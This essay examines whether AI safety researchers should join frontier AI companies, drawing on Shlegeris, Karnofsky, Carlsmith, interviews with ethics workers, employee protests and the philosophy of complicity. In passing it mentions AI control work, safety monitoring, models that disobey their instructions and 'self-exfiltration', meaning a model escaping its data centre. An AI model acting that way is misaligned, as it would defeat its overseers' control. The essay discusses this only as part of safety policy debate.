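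Another reader thought 3% was more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time, over four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more computers. If capacity grew tenfold, it would be 2% of the new total. The reader also said that OpenAI broke the promise, but gave no figure for what the team received. A safety team that accepts such an offer should ask whether its share will grow with the company and who can take it away.

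Other objections concerned isolation. The company might keep its teams apart, so that the ten never see the riskiest work. It might decide that people who worry about misaligned AI cause trouble, and stop hiring them. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a small trusted group could run the important project without telling the rest of the staff. The ten would then lose the information advantage that Shlegeris describes, even while working there. The critic with experience at Google added that this could all happen without anyone intending it, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people.

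Shlegeris conceded that at least some of the ten people would need drive and political skill, which he considers unusual among AI safety researchers. The group might achieve a lot or very little, depending on whether its members were chosen for those qualities.

In Hirschman's terms, the ten cannot credibly threaten to exit, because the company would not mind if they left. It tolerates them because they are so little trouble. That tolerance may be enough to get a monitoring system running, but it would not get them a five-month test instead of an eight-week one, because the delay would cost the company a great deal and everyone would notice it.

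### Karnofsky's case for a frontier company

Holden Karnofsky makes a more ambitious argument, about a company whose leaders do care. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board for four years, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described three ways of reducing risk that work much better for a company with some of the best or most popular models.

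Researchers inside a technology company can develop safeguards and make them so cheap that competitors have little reason not to copy them. They can also help the company become known as the responsible one. If that reputation helps it recruit good people, competitors have to look responsible too, and they may invent safeguards of their own. Researchers can also study how the company's models behave in tests and in ordinary use and publish what they find, which does not require competitors to do anything.

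Karnofsky compared the first route with campaigns to free hens from cages. In the shorter version of the interview published by its host, Rob Wiblin, he recalled that animal advocates had got further by asking food companies for pledges than by seeking new laws. A company would often give in after ten protesters turned up, because the change was cheap and the publicity was bad. He thought companies had since kept perhaps half of the pledges, or somewhat more.

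The comparison supports dividing the work between insiders and outsiders more than it supports working inside. In the egg campaigns, outsiders applied the pressure, and the campaigns worked because there was a cheap change to ask for. Karnofsky thinks someone has to find similarly cheap changes for AI. Company researchers are well placed to do that because they know what a safeguard would cost and can test it on real models. They would still need someone else to apply pressure.

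Karnofsky named several safety methods that had already spread or might spread. Companies throughout the industry now train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a technique that researchers developed partly for safety. Anthropic had also built filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and was working to make them cheap enough for others to use. He acknowledged that critics think the rating method spread because it makes AI products more useful, and that some doubt it makes them safer at all. Its success therefore shows that companies adopt safety methods that help their business, but is little evidence of whether they would adopt one that hurts it.

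Karnofsky said he is not neutral. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and said he could not offer a non-profit the neutrality that is one of its main strengths. He does not think everyone in the field should work at a company, and he praised several outside organisations. He also argued that AI development would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries avoided the companies. This claim about replaceability needs separate treatment.

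The three routes describe what a company can do, but a researcher also needs to know whether she could change what her company does. Karnofsky's account of his own job is more helpful on this point. He was helping to revise Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable, and taking the lead in deciding which threats the company should prepare for. He therefore had a real part in important decisions, but he was still hoping to persuade the company to plan for the danger that a few people might use AI to seize power, and few employees can be better placed to do so.

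Carlsmith raised a further doubt about his new job, which was to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to come from a system that disobeys its instructions. If they are right, better instructions will not help much, because an instruction not to take over the world is easy to write but hard to make a model obey.

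Carlsmith gave this objection some weight but thought the work was worth trying. He reasoned that a model might do something terrible while following its instructions, that there are many cases between obedience and open defiance, and that the wording of the instructions also affects other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power. His doubt applies to much safety work in companies, because employees can most easily contribute to what the company already wants written or built, and that may not be what matters most.

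### What ethics workers told interviewers

Shlegeris, Karnofsky and Carlsmith reasoned about what insiders could do, whereas *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with insiders. Of the 25 people interviewed, most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four others worked in machine learning but did not focus on ethics. The ethics workers dealt mainly with problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users, and less with the catastrophes that worry Shlegeris.

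Most said their colleagues were friendly and wanted to help. The difficulty was with senior managers. A former engineer, whom the researchers call Morgan, said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatened someone's product launch. A director outside the ethics team worked in a part of his company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. He bristled at the suggestion that he might consult the company's fairness specialists, saying that small teams could not audit everything and that such problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

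Launch dates caused much of the trouble. Product teams often came to the ethics workers after training a model and shortly before its planned release, when any serious change would cause a delay. Several interviewees had done better when they joined a project at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape it. The researcher with eight weeks to test a finished model has less chance of changing it, however good her arguments are.

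Managers also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers had few numbers to weigh against these. James, a doctoral student working as an intern, had to find evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. When other ethics workers showed engineers how to measure fairness, the engineers asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, and there was often no agreed answer.

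Reorganisations undid some of what the ethics workers had achieved. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. An employee who relies on persuasion needs to know whom to persuade, and has to start again when those people are moved to other teams.

The ethics workers sometimes succeeded. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Dave found out which team member the others listened to and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Others built automatic tools that took almost no effort to use.

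These successes fit Shlegeris's prediction that companies adopt measures when they are convenient and take few resources. They also suggest a limit to Kate's method. Several interviewees described products where the right answer was to leave AI out, which is hard to present to a product team as an improvement to its model.

People who pressed harder objections took a personal risk. Dave left one company because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed.

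A few researchers worked at companies that had begun to require an assessment at the start of every project and a committee's approval for sensitive ones. They mostly liked this arrangement because teams then had to listen to them. Many researchers also wanted regulation, which would give senior managers a reason to care and engineers a standard to meet.

The 25 interviews by Ali and colleagues may not be representative. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst stories may have been the least free to talk. Interviews also can't show what the companies would have done without any ethics staff.

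The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it is hard for an ethics team to influence product managers who do not know it exists.

Safety researchers at a frontier AI company may have more standing than these ethics workers did, especially where the founders share their fears. Karnofsky says safety is Anthropic's top priority. But Anthropic also has launch dates and competitors, and a sympathetic manager may still decide not to delay a model.

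### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Employee protests leave much more public evidence than employees' work to win over product managers one at a time. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation responsible for it, including two protests by Google staff against government contracts.

In March 2018 reports revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage with AI, under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to withdraw, and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

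This is good evidence that staff had influence. They made a specific demand, and Google largely met it within about three months. The employees don't deserve all the credit, since public-interest groups were also protesting and the press was watching. Pi and colleagues write that the protests halted the Maven contracts, which slightly overstates the result, since Google only declined to renew. The protest also changed what Google was willing to sell, but the Department of Defense could still buy from other companies.

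The second protest, against Project Nimbus, went differently. In May 2021 Google and Amazon signed this $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers signed letters and held demonstrations, saying the technology would help a military occupation. The companies answered that the service was not meant for military work. The contract forbids them to deny service to particular government bodies or to end it because of a boycott. Five years after the signing, the companies had still not withdrawn.

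Pi and colleagues explain failures such as Nimbus partly by the kind of harm involved. They argue that institutions treat a harm as less urgent when it lies in the future and people dispute who would be responsible for it. But this does not explain well why Nimbus turned out differently from Maven, because in both cases staff objected to military use however well the technology worked.

The terms of the contracts explain more. Google could end its part in Maven by not renewing the contract when it expired. To leave Nimbus, it would have had to break a large contract written with this kind of pressure in mind. Those terms made it harder to concede, so the same level of anger among staff achieved less. Employees who want to stop a project therefore have a much better chance before the company signs.

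A company can also retreat from a concession. Google wrote its own principles on weapons, and its employees could not go to court to enforce them. Even people with a legally binding settlement can wait a long time. In 2017 Idaho agreed to replace a tool it used to set people's Medicaid budgets, after a lawsuit that began in 2012. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt because it still had not carried out the agreement. Pi and colleagues conclude that making an institution keep its promise is a separate campaign that needs its own people and plans. For employees, this means somebody has to stay long enough to notice when the company stops keeping its promise.

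### When collective pressure works

Across the 43 cases, Pi and colleagues found six common responses to a challenge. Institutions denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, tried to stop people from complaining, defended the technology, kept the details secret, or made small concessions while delaying larger ones.

Only a few of the 43 cases involve employees confronting their own employer. The researchers also relied on public sources, so they could not count disputes that employees settled quietly. The cases probably make institutions look more stubborn than they are, because a company that changes its mind after one meeting does not get into the news.

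The quickest successes came when everyone could see who had suffered and who was responsible, and the institution had an easy alternative. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital used an algorithm to decide who would receive the first Covid-19 vaccines, and the algorithm left out doctors in training who were treating patients. The doctors protested, and within days the hospital apologised and went back to having people decide.

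A safety researcher who wants her company to slow down has almost none of these advantages. The harm she fears has not happened, a different company might cause it, and delay affects her company's main business. An open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had the same weaknesses. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter started a wide debate about regulation, but the companies did not pause.

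In such cases, Pi and colleagues recommend starting with evidence and procedures before demanding that an institution give up a system. Insiders can follow this advice by running tests that reveal a danger and pressing for a rule that no model is released until someone has read the results. Such a rule is easier to win when no launch is near, because nobody yet knows whose product it will delay. The evidence will persuade people outside only if the company lets its researchers publish it, and one reader of *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that a careless company might block publication or stop the research.

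Hollywood's writers applied stronger pressure by going on strike in May 2023, partly over the studios' use of AI. They returned in September with a contract that limited that use. A strike is a temporary, collective exit, and it worked because the studios needed the writers' scripts.

Safety researchers would find this harder to copy, since a company could probably go on training models for some time without them, but not without the engineers who run the training. To threaten a stoppage that management would fear, safety researchers need those engineers to join them, and a colleague can win them over much more easily than a stranger can.

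## What does staying cost a researcher in candour and judgment?

A researcher who hopes to win over her colleagues has to stay on good terms with them, which gives her a reason to keep some opinions to herself. James Thomson described the same pressure among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and published his account after leaving government.

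### The effectiveness trap

According to Thomson, an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. He could lose it by fighting the prevailing policy too often, so he gave way on one issue in the hope that people would listen to him on the next. Thomson saw this in young officials and in rich and famous men, whose place in history was secure but who feared losing their connection with power. The same reasoning kept people from resigning, since by staying they might still prevent a few bad things.

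This reasoning is hard to fault on any single occasion. Suppose the researcher with the eight-week schedule has a one-in-five chance of getting a longer test if she objects as forcefully as she can, but will have no say in anything afterwards. She expects the next model to be twice as dangerous. If she saves her objection for that one, she has the same chance of fixing a problem twice as large, so she waits. When the next model arrives, she expects its successor to be twice as dangerous again, so she keeps waiting. If this continues, she never objects to anything. Waiting makes sense only if she eventually objects, but the calculation gives her no way to decide when.

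Hirschman noticed a similar problem with leaving an organisation that does growing harm to the public. As the harm grows, its internal critics feel more strongly that they have to stay to prevent something worse, and the longer they put off leaving, the harder it becomes. Bad news usually drives people out of an organisation, but these critics take it as a reason to stay. They can also take good news as a reason to stay, since it suggests that they are making progress, so neither kind of news prompts them to leave.

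Critics who stay inside an institution are sometimes right to do so, because a few insiders who understand the danger may matter a great deal in a crisis. But critics who are preventing nothing would give the same reasons for staying as critics who are preventing disasters, and may be just as sure of them.

Hope makes the delay easier. After the bombing of North Vietnam began, Thomson and others in Washington got through the following months by telling themselves that they would "be in a conference in six months". They thought the escalation couldn't go on.

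### Dissenters whom everyone likes

Officials who did speak up often found their colleagues quite nice about it. Once George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, the others encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given him a full hearing before they escalated the war. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson admitted he enjoyed it when his own superior called him his "favorite dove".

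Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Johnson's greeting suggests that the people in the room knew in advance what Moyers would say and could allow for it. That is uncomfortable for anyone who measures her influence by how often managers invite her to meetings.

Thomson relied on his own memory and had to guess at other people's motives. He also conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left before the autumn of 1966. His account therefore leaves open whether Ball affected the war, but it does show that a polite hearing is weak evidence of influence.

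The administration also used the doubters to deal with the public, because they could talk to other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues at the White House, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted the president's replies to important critics and met delegations of angry Quakers, clergymen and academics, under orders to keep them away from policymakers. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

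### What an employee may say in public

An AI safety researcher is under less pressure than an official in wartime, but much of this could happen to her too. When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he discussed objections to people like him working at AI companies, including that the company may restrict what he says, that its money may influence him, that his beliefs may drift towards his colleagues', and that his presence may make the company look more trustworthy than it is.

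Carlsmith was used to writing in public, so he settled the terms for doing so before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, including his work on Claude's instructions. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the company's communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI.

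These terms are generous, but they give the company a veto over the subject on which his knowledge is now most unusual. Carlsmith also expected pressures outside his contract. Colleagues might disapprove, people would read him differently because of his employer, and he would be busy. He said that if he ended up writing much less in public than he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

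A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described the informal rules in more detail during an online debate about whether company staff should publicly call for a halt to AI development. As the researcher understood it, large companies let employees talk to journalists and podcasters if they trust those employees not to cause embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. Employees learn to use phrases that are hard to quote, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from its data centre. Someone who causes trouble probably keeps their job but is not allowed to give more interviews. The researcher thought that this was normal for a large company and that audiences should assume its employees are not fully speaking their minds.

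An opponent in the debate, who had written a book arguing for a global ban, thought this misled the public, because listeners who hear safety researchers sound cheerful on podcasts conclude that the experts have things under control. The opponent had heard several elected officials remark that people at the companies don't ask governments to stop everyone, as you might expect if they were really so worried. The opponent wanted researchers who would prefer a halt to say so briefly in every interview, and thought that anyone whose company forbade even this would do better to leave and say why.

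The DeepMind researcher did not think a ban was politically achievable, and fairly asked others to consider honest disagreement before they assumed corruption. But the researcher also gave a reason for silence that Thomson would have recognised: a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce the speaker's influence inside the company. An employee who reasons like this can easily see what she would lose by speaking, but she is likely to underestimate what the public loses by her silence, because that loss is spread over thousands of listeners she will never meet.

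Both agreed that it was worth trying to change minds inside the company. The researcher suggested widely circulating a memo arguing for a halt, since this carries much less risk of bad publicity. The critic thought a dozen respected people in one company could make it easier for their colleagues, and perhaps eventually its leaders, to say the same.

Some employees speak plainly. In the same debate, someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said, with about 70% confidence, that a global moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course. This person regularly said such things at work and saw little downside to it, but did not expect the same to be true at other companies. Someone at OpenAI opposed a pause but defended a colleague's freedom to argue for one. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI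 and Google DeepMind have signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban, but he had not signed that statement when a reader asked him about it. He explained that he was unsure how much public support a safe technology should need, wanted to think it through, and might still sign. Readers can believe him, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether an employee is silent because of caution, pressure or indecision. The people who spoke up in the debate are also a poor guide to everyone else, since those with the most to lose by speaking had the most reason to stay out of it.

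### Shares in the company

Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or options to buy them). One reader told Carlsmith that people who help judge whether a model is safe should not lose huge sums of money if they judge it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Employees might lose a great deal if their company gave up the race to build more advanced AI, and he did not want this to affect his decisions.

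He decided to accept the shares anyway, at least for now. He could donate some of the money, and he also wanted the security and freedom it would bring, including freedom to pay for his own projects or help his family. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, and he might give up the shares later. But giving them up will be harder once they are worth more, and he will be deciding after some years among people who kept theirs.

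Another Anthropic employee said they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed and did not expect to convince outsiders, but thought other pressures were much stronger, such as having a secure, prestigious job and being among the people who know what is going on. Statistical studies in other fields have linked funders' interests to researchers' findings, so an employee's sincerity does not settle whether financial interests affect their judgment.

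Giving the shares away does not remove the conflict either. An employee in the discussion said that Anthropic matches donations of equity, adding three dollars for each dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their shares. Take an early employee with shares worth $2 million who pledges half of them:

- At that price, charities receive $1 million from her and $3 million from the company.
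- If the shares lose half their value, and the match falls with them, she is $500,000 poorer and the charities are $2 million poorer.

She now has both her own finances and a good cause to worry about. If she cares deeply about the cause, the pledge could even make her more reluctant to do anything that lowers the share price.

A company could avoid the problem by paying cash instead of shares. Carlsmith considered whether it should do so for everyone, or only for safety staff while keeping their total pay the same. If companies do neither, safety researchers who refuse their shares will earn far less than colleagues who make the models more capable. Some good researchers who care about both safety and money would then choose to work on capabilities instead.

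Another problem is that an employee who resigns loses the shares she has not yet earned. In a discussion of *What if AI safety employees unionised?*, one reader could hardly imagine a large fraction of staff giving up such options. An outside offer that looked good in Hirschman's terms may be worth less than what she would leave behind.

Owning shares may, however, make an employee more believable when she says her company should slow down, because she would lose money by it. A reader of Carlsmith's announcement doubted that this works on the public, because many people already think companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive, but thought it could work with colleagues. An employee who owns shares can tell them that slowing down will hurt her savings as well as theirs, and that they should do it anyway.

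### How beliefs drift

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told people who joined a frontier company hoping to influence it that they were deluded and should quit. One reader, who took no position on that advice, drew from the piece the claims that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgment, and that they overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them.

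The reader supported the second claim by pointing out that whenever one person exerts influence, another receives it, so the two totals must be equal across a whole group. If almost everyone believes that they influence others more than others influence them, many of them are wrong. This does not show which ones, and a respected newcomer may change more minds than most. Still, she is one person among hundreds or thousands of colleagues, and she hears from them every day.

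Another reader of Elmore's post thought her advice was overstated and probably harmful if people took it literally. People who avoid the companies also have friends who agree with one another, so someone who turns down a job at Anthropic still faces social pressure on her beliefs.

Carlsmith thought he was lucky to have published many of his main views on AI before he joined. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with his new colleagues, but would not promise to avoid learning things that moved him closer to his colleagues' views. Such a promise would be silly, since he took the job partly to learn. If he becomes less worried in a few years, the cause could be reassuring evidence or his colleagues' attitudes, and he may not be able to tell which. His earlier writing helps because other people can compare it with his later views and ask what changed his mind. A particular experiment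 would be a more reassuring answer than a general feeling that the people in charge are sensible.

### The value of a respected name

Carlsmith worried that his move would make people trust Anthropic too much, so he explained what he did and did not endorse. He preferred Anthropic to some of its competitors and thought it probably did more good than harm. But he put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and said Anthropic might play an important part in that. He believed no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also said he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it.

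New employees rarely publish anything like this, and Anthropic deserves some credit for employing him on those terms. But most people who hear about his move will learn only that a philosopher who wrote about catastrophic AI now works there, and will never read his several thousand words of qualifications. *The moral critic of the AI industry* describes two reactions that depended little on the details. Elmore answered the announcement with "Sellout", while the interviewer at first felt some understanding for what looked like an anguished decision.

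The critic in the debate about public statements more broadly accused companies of using safety research to argue that the world should let them do such risky work. If that is true, a researcher's presence can help her company even if it ignores everything she finds, much as Thomson's colleague helped the White House by being visibly humane and well informed. She can limit this by publishing her disagreements, but only as far as her terms of employment allow. Some contracts have restricted criticism even by people who had left, as the dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements showed.

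### Setting a condition for leaving

A researcher who knows about these pressures can decide in advance what would make her leave. In *When would you leave Anthropic?*, the blogger lovkush argues that employees of frontier companies who fear a catastrophe should regularly publish their red lines, say whether they would leave if the company crossed them, and then do what they said. The reader who restated Elmore's argument also proposed milder "yellow lines" that would make an employee seriously reconsider staying. The same reader suggested living well below an AI company's salary and keeping enough friends elsewhere that leaving remains bearable.

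The idea addresses the flaw in Thomson's and Hirschman's cases because it specifies the event that counts. In practice, most conditions are too vague to specify one. A participant in the discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down* asked what companies' conditions for stopping are, how anyone will know they have been met, and why we should expect the companies to follow through. Employees should be able to answer the same questions about themselves.

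Rob Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky at what level of capability Anthropic would halt and call on others to do the same. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would not set a capability threshold. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. If nobody could be sure, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether rivals and governments would take it seriously or laugh. This is a sensible way to approach a hard decision, but it leaves the uncertain cases, probably most of them, to the judgment of people whose shares, colleagues and years of work by then give them reasons to continue.

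Carlsmith's own conditions for leaving have the same weakness. He says he would leave if he decided the job was a mistake, which anyone would say, or if he could not write roughly as much in public as he wanted, given his other priorities. Those priorities could change gradually until he no longer wanted to write as much.

The researcher with the shortened test could do better by writing that she will resign within thirty days if her company releases a frontier model after less than three months of testing. This condition depends on an event with a particular date, not on whether she still has influence. She should write it while no release is near. Since she may later be tempted to argue about what counts as testing, she could ask two people outside the company, who own no shares in it, to decide whether the condition has been met. They can do this only if the event is visible from outside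 or her contract lets her tell them about it. If the condition depended on confidential test results, she would be the only judge.

She also has to be able to afford to leave. If most of her wealth is in options that she would forfeit, her promise to leave is not very credible, and the company can work that out as easily as she can. Publishing the promise makes it harder to break, because people will remember it. But the company might then keep her away from information about testing, or stop listening to her because she is obviously preparing to go.

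A strict rule can also make her leave at the wrong moment, such as when the company shortens one test to fix a dangerous fault in a model that customers are already using. To allow for this, she could promise to resign unless she publishes an explanation for staying that convinces her two outsiders. She could then stay, but she would have to justify it to people with nothing to gain from it, whereas employees now have to justify only leaving.

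Even a promise that she keeps may achieve little on its own. In the discussion of a union for safety staff, another participant pointed out that an employee who resigns loses all her bargaining power with the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a joint promise instead. Each signer would agree to stop work that makes AI more capable for at least K months, once at least N employees at each frontier company in the world had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research, so they would not have to give up their jobs for good. Nobody would have to act before enough others had signed, which deals with the fear of stopping alone.

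The Anthropic employee who called the world's approach reckless would probably quit if a large share of staff at other companies felt the same and all the competitors could be expected to respond in kind, but did not believe that they would. The proposal has the same difficulty, because too few signatures at one company would release everyone else from the pledge. Its author therefore wanted to survey employees first, to find out whether they would sign any version of it and what was stopping them.

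## Does it matter that someone else would take the job?

A researcher who considers resigning will soon hear that it would change nothing, because the company would hire someone else. People often add that the replacement would care less about safety than she does. Philosophers were debating this argument long before AI companies existed, and their standard example is a chemist who needs work.

### George and his rival

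In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless and the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would push the research harder.

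Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. To them it seems obvious that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and doubted even more that it was obvious. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. On this view, if George refuses and his rival develops a nastier gas, that is the rival's doing, even though George could have prevented it.

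Williams used "integrity" to mean something closer to wholeness than to honesty. Some of a person's projects are so serious that they partly make her who she is, and she has integrity when her actions flow from them. George's opposition to chemical weapons is a commitment of this sort. The utilitarian asks him to treat it as one satisfaction among many, and to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would increase the total. In this case, he would have to set it aside because the person who would otherwise take the job is enthusiastic about chemical weapons.

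Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In his companion case, an army captain tells a visitor called Jim that if he shoots one of twenty prisoners, the other nineteen will go free. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he objected to what utilitarians leave out of the decision.

The AI safety researcher is in a more comfortable position than George. He could do good in the laboratory only by doing the job less well than his rival would, but her job is to make the product safer, and that may be the project she has built her life around. Her integrity is in question to the extent that her work also helps the company build something she thinks nobody should build yet.

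### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's argument in a 1975 essay, *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is also a scientist who takes up work on chemical and biological weapons. Glover pointed out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or supervising a gas chamber, since somebody will always take those jobs. But he thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find it hard to refute.

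Glover began by separating the argument that someone else would take the job from a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would miss a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it.

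A safety researcher cannot excuse herself by saying that her company employs thousands. If a thousand people together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, her share is about nine hours. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course, records a student's doubt that such a small share can make an act wrong. Whether it can depends on what the lost year is worth, and people who expect a catastrophe think it is worth a great deal.

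Sharing out the harm does not answer the older chemist's argument that the total will be the same whatever George does. Glover thought the common reply, "What if everyone took such jobs?", also fails, because a fair description of the choice has to include the rival. The question should be what would happen if every qualified chemist took the job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and again nothing would change. Leaving the rival out can lead to disastrous advice, such as that one country should disarm while its enemies do not.

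Glover found stronger arguments for refusing the job in the side effects of the choice. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for useful work, while the other applicants may not be choosing jobs by their usefulness. If she accepts, colleagues who respect her may think better of weapons research, and if she refuses on principle, they may think slightly worse of it. Refusing also lets her campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considered a scientist who accepts the job and works as slowly as he can without getting sacked. He warned that constant deception is hard to confine to one part of a life, and that a man who disgusts himself may not keep up any moral scheme for long.

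Williams had little patience with this kind of reply. He thought philosophers often invoked remote effects because they wanted a respectable answer, and that George was too obscure to set an example to anyone. Glover conceded much of this. If the scientist has no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, the side effects may not outweigh the reasons to take the job. George is in nearly this position, and Glover held that in such a case one should accept the argument and take the job.

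Glover rejected the alternative, a principle he took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a brave man lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. He admired people who live like this and pointed out that Solzhenitsyn's example had done immense good. But he thought we confuse admiring someone's character with approving every choice that comes from it, and that avoiding wrongdoing ourselves may leave other people worse off. At the end of his essay, he added that those who accept the no-difference argument should sometimes keep quiet about it.

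### Degrees of complicity

George could take the job for Glover's reasons and still bear some blame. Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to measure how much in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, and a bystander whose conduct has no causal effect is less than complicit.

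They account for replaceability through what they call centrality. They list the ways the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and ask in what proportion of them the person's contribution is necessary. If there is a 90% chance that the laboratory will find someone else, George's work is necessary in at most the remaining 10%, which reduces his contribution without eliminating it. In their firing squad example, four bullets reach the heart at once, so no single marksman makes the difference, but each shot would have been essential if the other three guns had jammed. In Williams's case the rival is certain to accept the job, but few real employers could guarantee a replacement.

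Other things being equal, a contribution is worse if fewer steps separate it from the wrong it contributes to, or if nobody can reverse it. It also matters who made the plan. For example, two scientists might work on a nuclear bomb, one who helped plan it and another who does a technical job to someone else's specification for the pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, sets out their formula for blame:

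blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose, with invented scores, that the weapons programme has a badness of 10, and that George is fully responsible for his choice (1), makes a contribution of 0.1 and does not share the laboratory's purpose (0). His blame score is 1. A rival who contributes as much but wants the weapons to succeed, with a shared purpose of 2, scores 3. Someone who does the work at gunpoint has no responsibility and scores 0.

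The scores are arbitrary, and the formula oddly adds the same amount of blame for sharing a purpose whether the wrong is large or small. But it still helps distinguish between people whom critics of AI companies tend to condemn together. An engineer who trains the next model and hopes it will beat the competition is closer to the harm, and more sympathetic to the plan, than someone who tests that model for dangerous behaviour. All of this assumes that the company is doing something wrong, which many of its employees would deny.

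Lepora and Goodin had in mind aid workers, who sometimes have to supply a warlord to feed the people he controls. They think this can be the right thing to do, but that the aid worker should admit she is contributing to a wrong and not plead that her intentions were pure.

### The sum, and what people leave out of it

The argument that someone worse would take the job is partly a claim about quantities, so it can be written as a sum. Let s be the good a researcher does by making the technology safer from inside, and h the harm she does by speeding it up. If she leaves, the company replaces her with probability r, and the replacement does good s' and harm h'. Her work outside is worth o. Staying is better if

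s − h > r(s' − h') + o

In an invented example, a researcher at a company does 5 units of good and 3 of harm, in arbitrary units. If she leaves, the company has a 90% chance of finding a replacement, who would do 1 unit of good and 2.8 of harm. She could do 3 units of good outside the company.

- If she stays, the result is 5 − 3 = 2.
- If she leaves, it is 0.9 × (1 − 2.8) + 3 = 1.38.

She should stay. If her outside work were worth 4 instead of 3, and nothing about the company or the replacement changed, leaving would be worth 2.38 and she should go.

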